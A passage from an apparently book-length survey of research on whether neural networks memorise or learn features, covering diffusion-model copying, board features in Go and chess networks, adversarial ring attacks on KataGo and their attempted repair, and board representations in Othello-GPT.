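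When the 50,000-image network replaced the other network only at medium noise levels, between 0.14 and 8.4, the share of copies fell from 92.2% to zero. The opposite swap raised it from zero to 92.2%. Swaps at higher or lower noise levels made almost no difference.

Dodson and colleagues' explanation is that copying requires the exact formula to favour a single training image and the noisy training images to cover the inputs the network receives during generation. At high noise, the formula averages over many images. It favours one at low noise, but the training inputs then lie so close to the training images that training hardly determines what the network does elsewhere. Both conditions therefore hold only at intermediate noise levels. In a further test on 2,000 pictures of cars, leaving noise levels 1 to 5 out of training cut the share of copies from 78.8% to 0.7% and improved a standard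 score of image quality.

### Too little room to memorise

A network might fail to copy only because it is too small to store its training set. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, studied this with artificial data whose true distribution they knew. Each of *N* training examples came from one of *K* round clusters in a *d*-dimensional space. They trained a denoising formula with *M* adjustable centres and an adjustable cluster width, in place of an ordinary network. This model can represent the true clusters when *M* = *K*. When *M* = *N*, it can become the exact memorising formula by putting a centre on every training example and shrinking the width to zero.

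They compared the training losses of two reference solutions, one that uses the true clusters and one that stores *M* of the training examples and ignores the rest. Beyond the loss that even the exact optimum incurs, these are about

true clusters: dv / (rv + 1)

*M* stored examples: C(1 − M/N)dv

Here *v* is the variance within a cluster, *r* is the ratio of signal to noise, and *C* is a constant between 1 and 2. The second loss falls towards zero as *M* approaches *N*, so at some size storing examples starts to give the lower loss. This crossover comes at a fixed fraction of *N* for a given mix of noise levels. Buchanan and colleagues proposed that trained models switch from generalising to memorising at this point.

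To check, they trained models of many sizes for various combinations of *N*, *d* and *K*, and recorded the smallest *M* at which at least half of the generated samples were copies by the same one-third test. The switch came at about four fifths of *N*, or 160 centres for 200 examples. For combinations held back from the fitting, the prediction was off by only one or two centres on average. The theory predicted that the switch would be proportional to *N*, but the four-fifths figure is less impressive because it came from adjusting the importance of each noise level to match the results. A similar switch appeared when the data were simple pictures of clothes in random colours.

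Gradient training can evidently learn the true distribution even when the model has room to store most of its examples. But the researchers built the form of the answer, a set of round clusters, into the model, so the experiment can't show whether an ordinary network would discover structure that wasn't built in.

### Too little time to memorise

Many image networks are large enough to memorise their training images but don't. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets with 4 million weights on sets of between 128 and 32,768 small grey pictures of celebrities' faces. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, however many faces there were. Copies of the training images began to appear after about 300 steps per image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and nearly 10 million for 32,768. If training stops between these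 two times, the network generates new faces of good quality. In grokking the order is reversed, and networks memorise before they generalise.

Copying started later with larger sets even when every training step used the whole set, so that all the networks had seen each face equally often. The delay therefore can't be due only to networks seeing each face more often when there are fewer of them. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the exact formula. At low noise, the formula's output changes abruptly between the neighbourhood of one training image and the next, and networks tend to learn smooth functions long before jagged ones.

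Marion and Wu checked these findings on colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They varied the number of images from 2,048 to 16,384, the size of the U-Net from 3 million to 201 million weights, the learning rate, and the number of images per training step. The time before memorisation again grew in proportion to the number of images. Larger networks began to memorise sooner, but the best images they produced before then were better. More data also improved the images, but delayed memorisation. The ratio of capacity to data can't explain this pattern by itself, because then a larger network should have the same effect as a smaller data set.

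They think early stopping largely explains why big diffusion models don't memorise, since nobody trains on millions of images for long enough. That seems right about wholesale copying, although Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which the commercial generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced some of their training images. Early stopping also doesn't explain why the solution a network reaches first produces recognisable things. Marion and Wu consider this the more pressing question, but the usual measurements helped them little with it. Standard scores compare the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and the scores hardly depended on whether the real ones came from the training or test set, even as a network went from making new images to making copies. The scores also showed a form of double descent during training, which Marion and Wu could not explain and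 did not see on ImageNet.

### A mosaic of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, look for the answer in the architecture. They worked out the best denoiser that, like a convolutional network, bases its prediction for each pixel on a surrounding patch and applies the same rule everywhere. For the pixel at position *p*, with the surrounding noisy patch x_p, it predicts

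m_p(x) = Σ_q w_q c_q, with w_q proportional to exp(−‖x_p − q‖²/2s²)

The sum runs over every patch *q* in every training image, and c_q is the pixel at the centre of that patch. This is the memorising formula with patches in place of whole images. Distant parts of the picture can now converge to patches from different training images, so the result is a mosaic that may not resemble any single training image.

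If the training set is one all-black image and one all-white image, the original formula can generate only those two. With patches of three by three pixels, the new formula can generate any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. It can generate stripes two pixels wide, for example, but not a single black pixel on white. The number of patterns it can generate grows exponentially with the size of the image.

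Kamb and Ganguli then started the formula and the trained convolutional networks from the same noise and compared the resulting pictures one by one. They used image collections of handwritten digits, clothes and faces, as well as CIFAR-10. They took only the patch size at each noise level from the trained networks. This size shrank from large at the start to under about five pixels near the end. The formula explained about 90% or more of the variation in a typical picture. It also predicted some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs, which can occur because a patch a few pixels wide doesn't show how many legs are elsewhere in the picture.

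The interpolation view is nearly right for these networks if it refers to patches of images rather than whole images. A formula that uses plain pixel distance and no learned features produced nearly the same new images as the networks. Novel images alone are therefore poor evidence that a generator has learned features.

The result has limits. The formula compares each noisy patch with every training patch, and CIFAR-10 contains about 51 million of them. A trained network has to reach a similar output by some other computation in its hidden layers, which the comparison did not cover. The preference for small patches also may not come only from the architecture. Dodson and colleagues mention work by Artem Lukoianov and others that connects it to the statistics of the images. If so, the network learns it at least in part. The U-Net trained on faces matched a version of the formula that uses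 only patches from the same position in the picture, so it had apparently learned where eyes and mouths belong.

The fit is also weaker for more modern image generators, many of which include attention layers that connect distant parts of a picture. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the patch formula explained 77% of the variation in a typical picture, compared with 48% for the original memorising formula. In many cases the network seemed to turn part of the mosaic into a coherent object on a smoother background. Kamb and Ganguli have no quantitative theory of that step, which is where a defender of learned features would look first for evidence.

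### Memorisation without copies

A generator can depend on its particular training images without ever copying one. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, call this structural memorisation, by which they mean a systematic difference in how a model treats training images and unseen ones. They added noise at 64 levels to 8,192 images of each kind, ran well-known diffusion models on them, and calculated

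G = (error on unseen images − error on training images) / error on training images

On both ImageNet and CIFAR, this gap grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller data sets, and it peaked at medium noise. Eventually the error on unseen images began to rise while the error on training images kept falling. Bonnaire and colleagues had found almost no gap early in training, but they measured it at a single, low noise level.

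Kaiser and Kollmann used a small model to study a possible source of the gap. They placed training points and unseen points alternately around a circle and blurred the exact memorising formula by an adjustable amount. The gap was large when the blur was slight or the points were sparse, because the formula then pulls noisy values towards individual training points and away from the unseen points between them.

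They also compared each prediction the network made while generating images with the 20 most similar training images and the 20 most similar unseen images of the same class. They measured similarity with DINOv2, a separate image network that turns pictures into lists of features. The predictions were closer to the training images, and longer training widened the difference. Similarity to unseen images did not fall, however, so the models were becoming more realistic in general as well as closer to their training set.

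The gap became much smaller when Kaiser and Kollmann made a network denoise small patches separately and stitched the results together. They infer that networks tend to memorise how distant parts of a picture fit together, while local patterns generalise more easily. However, cutting up the image probably also makes the network less accurate, which may explain part of the effect, since a less accurate denoiser has a smaller gap in their own circle model. If they are right, networks rely most on particular examples where a meaningful feature would be most useful, because a fact such as "a shirt has two sleeves" concerns distant parts of a picture.

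Diffusion models can clearly generalise beyond copying, but none of these experiments examined a network's internals for a feature that represents a sleeve or a face. A network can pass a test for copies whether it has such a feature or merely assembles patches well.

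## Board features in Go and chess networks that training never asked for

The experiments on image generators compared finished pictures with formulas, but researchers who study Go networks have examined the activations themselves. No network could look up whole Go positions, so the open question is whether it adds up remembered patches of the board or works out who controls each area, as human players do. Go is well suited to testing this because a simple program can calculate many properties of a position exactly, and a researcher can add one stone and see which activations change. Researchers have used these methods to find several features that the networks were not trained to detect. They have also found a kind of position that the strongest programs misjudge so badly that a person who knows how to create it can beat them.

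### A little Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the empty points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, and two touching stones there have six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. A group with only one liberty left is in atari.

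An eye is an empty point that a single group surrounds. A group with two eyes can never be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. At the end of the game, players score the points they occupy or surround, so whoever controls more territory usually wins.

In a ladder, the attacker puts a small group in atari, the defender adds a stone to gain a second liberty, and the attacker puts the group in atari again from the other side. This zigzag continues diagonally until it reaches the edge of the board, where the attacker captures the group. If one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the path, the group can connect to it and escape. A player may therefore have to check the far side of the board to judge a ladder.

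### What engineers supply

Most strong programs follow the design of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. A convolutional network takes the board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses the network to explore continuations, and the number of positions it examines for each move is called the number of visits. The program plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to predict the winner and the moves the search favoured.

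Some programs give the network extra help. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes one of them, KataGo, which became the strongest freely available Go program. Its network receives maps of the stones that have one, two or three liberties, the stones that a ladder can capture, and the moves that would start a successful ladder. It is also trained to predict the final score and who will own each point at the end. Wu explains that the ownership map shows where a lost game went wrong, which the result alone does not reveal. Without the ownership and score targets, KataGo took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Without the extra inputs and two minor adjustments, it took about 1.55 times as long.

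KataGo is trained to predict territory, so a map of territory inside it shows only that the network learned what its training required. Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, is more informative because it receives only the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it is, with nothing about liberties, ladders or territory. It does still receive the board itself, unlike Othello-GPT, which receives only a list of moves.

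Researchers have to check separately for each property whether the network received it as an input or learned it, since a network that receives liberties as an input can still provide evidence about whether networks learn to represent territory.

### A map of territory from predicting moves

Before creating KataGo, David Wu trained a series of networks called GoNN to predict the next move in games between strong human players. Each layer of these networks has many channels, and each channel has one activation for every point on the board. In late 2017 Wu added a side branch with 16 channels. The network summarised each of these channels over the whole board and used the summaries to adjust its scores for the possible moves. Training used neither the score nor the winner of the game.

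When Wu displayed the 16 channels for various positions, most of them made sense to him as a Go player. One was active in areas that the player to move controlled, and another in areas that the opponent controlled. Others marked urgent fights or helped to distinguish the opening from the endgame. Knowing who controls which areas helps to predict the next move, because players who are ahead tend to choose safer moves.

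Inspecting maps by eye is weak evidence, though. A program that blurred the stones, spreading some influence from each one to the points around it, would also produce something roughly like territory, and even a network with random weights may do some blurring. One of Wu's later maps is harder to explain this way because it showed that a group of white stones in one corner was dead, meaning White could no longer save it. A blur would have given that corner to White. Still, Wu didn't compare the maps with the final ownership of each point or change a territory channel to see whether the predicted moves changed. Removing the whole side branch made the predictions worse, but that removed all 16 channels at once.

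### Words that commentators use

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used probes and controls to test two Go networks. One had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played like a good amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, a much stronger program that Facebook trained by self-play in the style of AlphaGo Zero.

The labels came from about 458,000 comments on 9,524 full-size games, written by volunteers for weaker players. For each of 30 common Go terms, Tomlin and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from a layer's activations whether the comment on a position contained the term. They also trained probes for 60 control words that were not Go terms. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random position whose comment contained the word above a random one whose comment did not. Guessing scores 0.5,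 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The probes predicted Go terms better than control words, by a margin too large to be chance. They also did better on the imitation network than on a copy with random weights, a comparison Tomlin and colleagues report only for that network. The imitation network received liberty counts and information about ko as inputs, so its results for "atari" and "ko" are little evidence that it discovered these features itself. Probes of ELF OpenGo, which did not receive those inputs, scored higher on both terms.

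The scores are modest partly because the labels are noisy. Commentators often don't mention an atari that both players can see, and they use "up" in many senses. For patterns that a simple rule can detect, such as walls and cuts, the average scores were 0.96 and 0.98. Probes detected these patterns best from early layers and the commentators' terms best from later ones. Since the probes also had access to the raw board, this is some evidence that the network's processing makes the concepts easier to extract.

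One control word, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms. The networks are unlikely to have a feature for this word. It probably scored well because it appears in comments on particular kinds of position, and some Go terms could have scored well for the same reason. Tomlin and colleagues do not claim that the networks use the information the probes detect.

### A ladder signal in Leela Zero

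Haoxing Du, then an intern at Redwood Research, tested whether Leela Zero uses a feature of this kind. She made 50 pairs of boards, each showing the start of a ladder. The boards in a pair were identical except that one contained a ladder breaker. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the probability the network gave to continuing the ladder was 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it.

Du then ran the network on the board without a breaker, but replaced some of its activations with those from the matching board with one. If the replaced activations carry the relevant information, the network should respond as if the breaker were there. She measured this by

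effect = (log p_patched − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without)

where *p* is the probability of the ladder move. The effect is 0% if the replacement changes nothing and 100% if it accounts for the whole difference.

Replacing one channel, number 118 of 256, in the first five of the network's 40 blocks changed only 1,805 numbers but had an effect of 79.9%. That is enough to lower the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. Replacing channels is more informative than the Golden Gate Bridge experiment because the network itself produces the new values when there is a breaker.

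Channel 118 responds almost as early as it can. Each block contains two convolutions, each of which can carry information only one point further across the board. In one of Du's examples, the breaker can't affect the ladder move before the fourth block, and by about then the channel differs sharply between the two boards.

However, channel 118 seems to mark only whether something stands in the way along a diagonal, and other parts of the network must determine whether there is a ladder at all. When Du moved one stone so that the ladder disappeared, the move probabilities changed completely, but the channel stayed nearly the same. Du studied ladders that run in one of the four possible directions, and two colleagues found a similar but separate channel for each of the others. The network judged ladders much worse when their starting length differed from the two lengths in her data. Du thinks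 it does poorly on long ladders because people and programs rarely play them out, so the training games contain few of them.

Leela Zero seems to have several partial rules for ladders, whereas a beginner learns one rule that works for any length and direction. This fits Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. Du also couldn't say how the network computes channel 118. The components she identified as important for forming it reproduced only about 40% of its effect.

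Du also found that Leela Zero stores most of its information about passing, a legal move with no location on the board, along the top edge of its maps. She predicted from the weights that the network would be more likely to pass when its best moves were in the third row from the bottom. To test this, she built such a position and rotated it. Rotation makes no difference in Go, but the network was two to three times as likely to pass in the predicted orientation as in the others. The network therefore uses an internal quantity that clearly affects its output but has no meaning in the game.

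### Rings of stones

In 2022 KataGo was far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another network solely to beat it. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It trained against fixed copies of KataGo, progressing from weak versions to stronger ones, and used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training.

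The first adversary trained against KataGo tricked it into passing too early. After a fixed rule blocked this, another adversary found a different weakness. It leads KataGo to surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a large ring of connected stones, then encloses the ring from outside and captures it. A human player would see the danger and save the ring, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

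This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Amateurs can easily beat it, so it doesn't win by being good at Go.

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are high for a player that loses to amateurs, which should win almost no games against such programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Others have since used it against several more programs.

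### Counting liberties from stone to stone

In an online discussion of the attack, Wu proposed an explanation based on how information moves through a convolutional network. Each layer can pass information only between neighbouring points, so counting the liberties of a large group takes many layers. A natural way to count them is to pass a running total along the group, with each stone adding its own liberties.

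Suppose a group has eight stones and each stone has one liberty of its own, so the correct total is eight. At every step, each stone takes the total that has arrived from the stone behind it, adds one for its own liberty, and passes the result to the next stone. This happens in both directions. Each stone's estimate is the sum of the two totals that have reached it, plus one for its own liberty.

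In a row of eight stones with one liberty each, the third stone eventually receives two liberties from one side and five from the other, which makes eight with its own. The total then stops growing because the row has ends. A ring has no ends, so after seven steps the same seven liberties have reached each stone from both sides. The estimate is 7 + 7 + 1 = 15, which counts every liberty twice except the stone's own.

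| Steps | Third stone in a row | Any stone in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 8 | 15 |
| 20 | 8 | 41 |

If we remove one stone from the ring, the other seven form a row and the procedure correctly returns seven. A procedure that also works for rings has to track which liberties it has already counted, which takes more of the network's capacity. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to search a graph and forget to record which nodes it has visited.

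The example uses eight stones only to keep the arithmetic short. Wu expects small rings, such as the stones around a single-point eye, to cause no trouble, because they are extremely common and a few layers can cover the whole shape. He estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. If he is right, training would put very little pressure on the network to replace the simple procedure with the correct one.

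This is a hypothesis, and nobody has found the running totals inside a network. Wu says he is more than 70% confident that it is roughly right, at least as a combination of architecture and scarce data. His best evidence is that, across many positions KataGo misjudged, the error disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the group inside stayed surrounded. He also found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo badly misjudged such rings. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two boards that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. A few channels in layer 26 differed strongly, but earlier layers showed no such pattern. These findings link the error to closed rings, but they don't show that the network counts anything twice.

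The simple version of the hypothesis fits KataGo badly, because the network's inputs mark stones with one, two or three liberties. It therefore has the correct count by the time a ring is down to three, yet it often remains confident until just before the capture. It may be miscounting something other than literal liberties. Wu has pointed out that strong players care more about how many moves a capture would take, which can differ from the number of liberties. He has also suggested that eyes would be easier to study. If partial eyes are also added up as a total passes round the ring, the network might treat the group as having two eyes and being safe whatever happens around it.

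### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon lost almost every game against the new versions. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against one of these versions, it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

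Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In the first, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in nine alternating rounds. In the second, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, whose attention layers can connect distant points directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. They estimated that it played at the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move. The table gives the results of ring attacks. In every row except the first, the adversary had trained further to beat the defended program.

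| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the nine-round version, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096 visits. But Tseng and colleagues found that learning to handle one kind of ring didn't carry over smoothly to others. The adversaries varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. Human players find these variations equally easy to deal with, but the defended program usually beat the versions it had trained on and lost to the next one.

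Another attack, which doesn't use rings, leads KataGo to give away two stones when the rule against repeating a position prevents it from taking a stone back. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. KataGo's inputs mark the moves that this rule forbids, so a network can receive a feature as an input and still fail to use it when it matters.

The vision transformer result counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution, although he had said he didn't know how a transformer would do. The transformer even lost 2.5% of its games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. The rest of the explanation could still be right, because a rule that doesn't record what it has already counted is simpler in any architecture, and large rings are just as rare in a transformer's training games. Tseng and colleagues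 suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never meet an opponent that attacks its rings, and so never learn to defend them.

The researchers think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program safe. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how a 2026 version would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

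### A general procedure that is wrong

Supporters of the interpolation view can fairly say that the rings confirm their prediction. Hasson and colleagues expect networks to fail where the training data has gaps, and large rings are one such gap. The repairs fit this view even better, because new variations of the ring should have made little difference if KataGo had learned the correct rule from the added positions.

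But the original failure doesn't look like a blend of stored boards. Adding the stone that closes a ring barely changes a board's point-by-point similarity to the training boards, yet it changes KataGo's judgement from right to badly wrong. If the network works by similarity, its measure must depend on how stones connect, which is the kind of structure defenders of learned features mean. The procedure in Wu's hypothesis also applies to any group that doesn't loop back on itself, including shapes that never occurred in training. Like the Pizza algorithm for modular addition, it is general but fails on a predictable set of inputs.

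If he is right, ordinary probing would have missed the problem. On groups without large rings, the running total equals the true number of liberties, so a probe trained on normal games could read the count almost perfectly, and researchers would conclude that the network represents liberties. The two differ only on boards that rarely appear in the data. To find out which one the network computes, researchers have to construct such boards, which the adversary found by trial and error.

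The network's mechanism may be messier than the hypothesised running total with one flaw. Before anyone found the ring attack, Leela Zero's users had collected positions in which it failed to recognise that a large group was in atari or soon would be. Wu has said that these suggest many rules of thumb that almost always work, rather than a single correct algorithm. The published experiments don't settle which explanation is right, and both may be partly true, since a network could combine a rough total with corrections for common shapes.

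### Concepts and look-ahead in chess

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess only by playing itself. Thomas McGrath and others, whose work Tomlin and colleagues mention, used linear probes to look for many chess concepts throughout AlphaZero's training. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish, a chess program with hand-written rules for things like king safety. The probes could read many of these concepts from AlphaZero's activations, and the researchers could trace when and in which layers they appeared. Since AlphaZero saw no human games, it can't have learned the concepts by imitating people. But some of them are simple functions of the board, such as which side has more pieces, so a good probe score for those is weak evidence that the network learned anything.

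Concepts that people don't already have are harder to find, because they have no labels. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that distinguished its chosen lines of play from inferior ones. They kept the directions that were unusual in human games and that helped another network learn to choose AlphaZero's moves. Then they gave four grandmasters chess puzzles based on these directions, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles, where all four improved. With so few players, practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that a network can have features that are meaningful to experts who had no name for them.

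In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues tested whether the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, an open program in the style of AlphaZero, represents future moves. They ran the network without its usual search, on puzzles with one clearly best line of play in which the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. A probe could read the player's second move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy before any of these moves were played. Merely linking familiar patterns to good first moves would not obviously require representing the second.

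The researchers also replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered position. This usually disrupted the choice of the first move far more at the square where the second move would end than at most other squares. So the network appears to use information about the later move when it chooses the current one. However, the researchers selected the puzzles because the best line was clear, and many ordinary positions offer several reasonable continuations. The experiment therefore shows that the network can look ahead in forcing positions, but not how much its normal play depends on doing so.

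## Networks trained on Othello moves and planetary orbits

Unlike the Go and chess networks, Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves, so it must infer where the discs are. Researchers can read the board from its activations, edit the activations to represent a different board, and check whether the predicted moves change to match. Other researchers have trained networks on the paths of planets to see whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that causes them. In the best-known experiment, the network predicted orbits almost perfectly but did not learn the force.

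### From a list of moves to a board

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. On each move, a player must place a disc so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change to the player's colour. Discs stay on their squares for the rest of the game but may change colour many times.

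Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. It received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for every square where players can place a disc. The symbols didn't show which squares are adjacent, such as B4 and C4. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers and represents each point in the game with a vector of 512 activations.

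The first two moves of a game show what the network has to work out. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. Black opens at C5, which turns the white disc on D5 black. If White replies at C6, D5 lies on the diagonal between C6 and the white disc on E4, so it turns white again. The disc on D5 has then changed colour twice, although neither player placed a disc there.

In new games, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for a network with random weights. To check that it hadn't memorised whole games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open at C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still 0.02% on sequences missing from the training set. This rules out looking up whole games, but a network could still do well by combining remembered fragments.

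Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than their lowest error rate of 26.7% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at best, compared with 25.4% on random weights. These probes evidently couldn't calculate the board by themselves, so training must have made the board much easier to extract.

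### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed only because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. The network instead represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

Suppose that along some direction the network stores an owner value, +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for a disc of the opponent. Let the turn be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. If black counts as +1 and white as −1, then

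colour = owner × turn

The same activation therefore means black at one move and white at the next. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, and no weighted sum of two signs gives their product, which is the same difficulty as in the parity problems. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer, compared with 75.0% for colours. The labels also suit the game because the same rules, stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", apply to both players.

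Nanda and colleagues' baseline looks too low. Their probes scored below 38% on a network with random weights, although guessing each square's most common state at that stage of the game scores 62%. Li and colleagues' linear probes for colours had scored over 70% with random weights. Probes on the trained network score far above all these figures. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports similar board features in seven language models, so the finding doesn't seem to depend on one network.

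### Editing the board

If the network uses the board state that the probes decode, changing that state should change the moves it predicts. After Black opens at C5, White can play C4, C6 or E6. If the disc on D5 were white, C6 would be illegal, and B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. Li and colleagues made edits like this by adjusting the activations from the middle layers onward until the probe's output matched the new colour.

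They then compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, and counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included. Over 1,000 positions, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game could reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is difficult to explain as a blend of stored games, because no stored game leads to those boards.

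Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the activation vector, p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the strength. Changing the owner of a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, and emptying a square left 0.02. They also found directions for the discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting one of these directions cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network represents changes to the board as well as the board itself.

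However, the network also has ways to find legal moves without its internal board. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. Most empty squares are legal near the end, so simpler cues may be enough there. Edits to the internal board still work in late positions, cutting the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network uses several mechanisms at once.

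### Rules for small parts of the board

The probes and edits don't show how the network works out the state of the board. A person would replay the game and update the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about one layer per move to do this. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and a game can last up to 60 moves.

In 2024 Jennifer Lin and others argued in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the network relies on many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one unit in an early layer responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player.

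That is often correct, because a disc on A4 captures B4 and C4 if they belong to the opponent and D4 belongs to the player. But it is wrong if every other disc in the column belongs to the opponent and A4 was legal because of a different line. Other units would then have to correct the mistake. This fits the group's observation that parts of the network repeatedly strengthen and weaken the representation of the board as activations pass through the layers. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network also contains one compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only heuristics.

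In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to each unit to predict its activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the squares, the last move and the discs it turned. The tree explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced well-explained units with the trees, but did much worse when they deleted those units.

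They also switched off the units that respond to one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a certain diagonal. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell by 0.062 on average when that pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 when another pattern did. It fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern and 0.76% of positions with another. The units evidently do what the trees describe, but switching them off usually did not reduce the move's probability to near zero, so other mechanisms must contribute.

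These findings support local rules better for choosing legal moves than for working out the board. Most of the units that follow simple rules are in layers 5 and 6, where the network turns a board into a list of legal moves. The computation in earlier layers, which work out the board, seems more distributed. Singh and colleagues mention work by Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow such rules.

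The finished board representation may also be more orderly than a list of separate facts. A linear probe uses 192 unrelated directions, one for each of the three states of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe in which squares and states have separate vectors:

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

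The vector r_s represents square *s*, f_c represents the state "mine", "yours" or "empty", and the probe calculates the matrix B from the activations. With 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, the probe was 99% accurate. Edits based on it changed the predicted moves correctly, even when they altered several squares at once.

Lee and colleagues note that their probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear one. However, a linear probe needs only 65,536, because its answer depends only on the differences between a square's three directions, so two directions per square are enough. More interestingly, the vectors for the squares ended up arranged by row and column, although the probe received no information about the layout. Some of this order may come from the games, where neighbouring squares tend to be in related states. Li and colleagues saw a jumbled version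 of the grid even in probes of a random network.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, inserted illegal moves into ordinary games and found that a linear probe could tell them from legal moves with 89% accuracy. This isn't very surprising, since the network was trained to predict legal moves. They also built a detector that needs no labels. It measures how far the activation vector travels from one move to the next, compares the distances before and after each move, and treats unusually short steps as a sign of an illegal move. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

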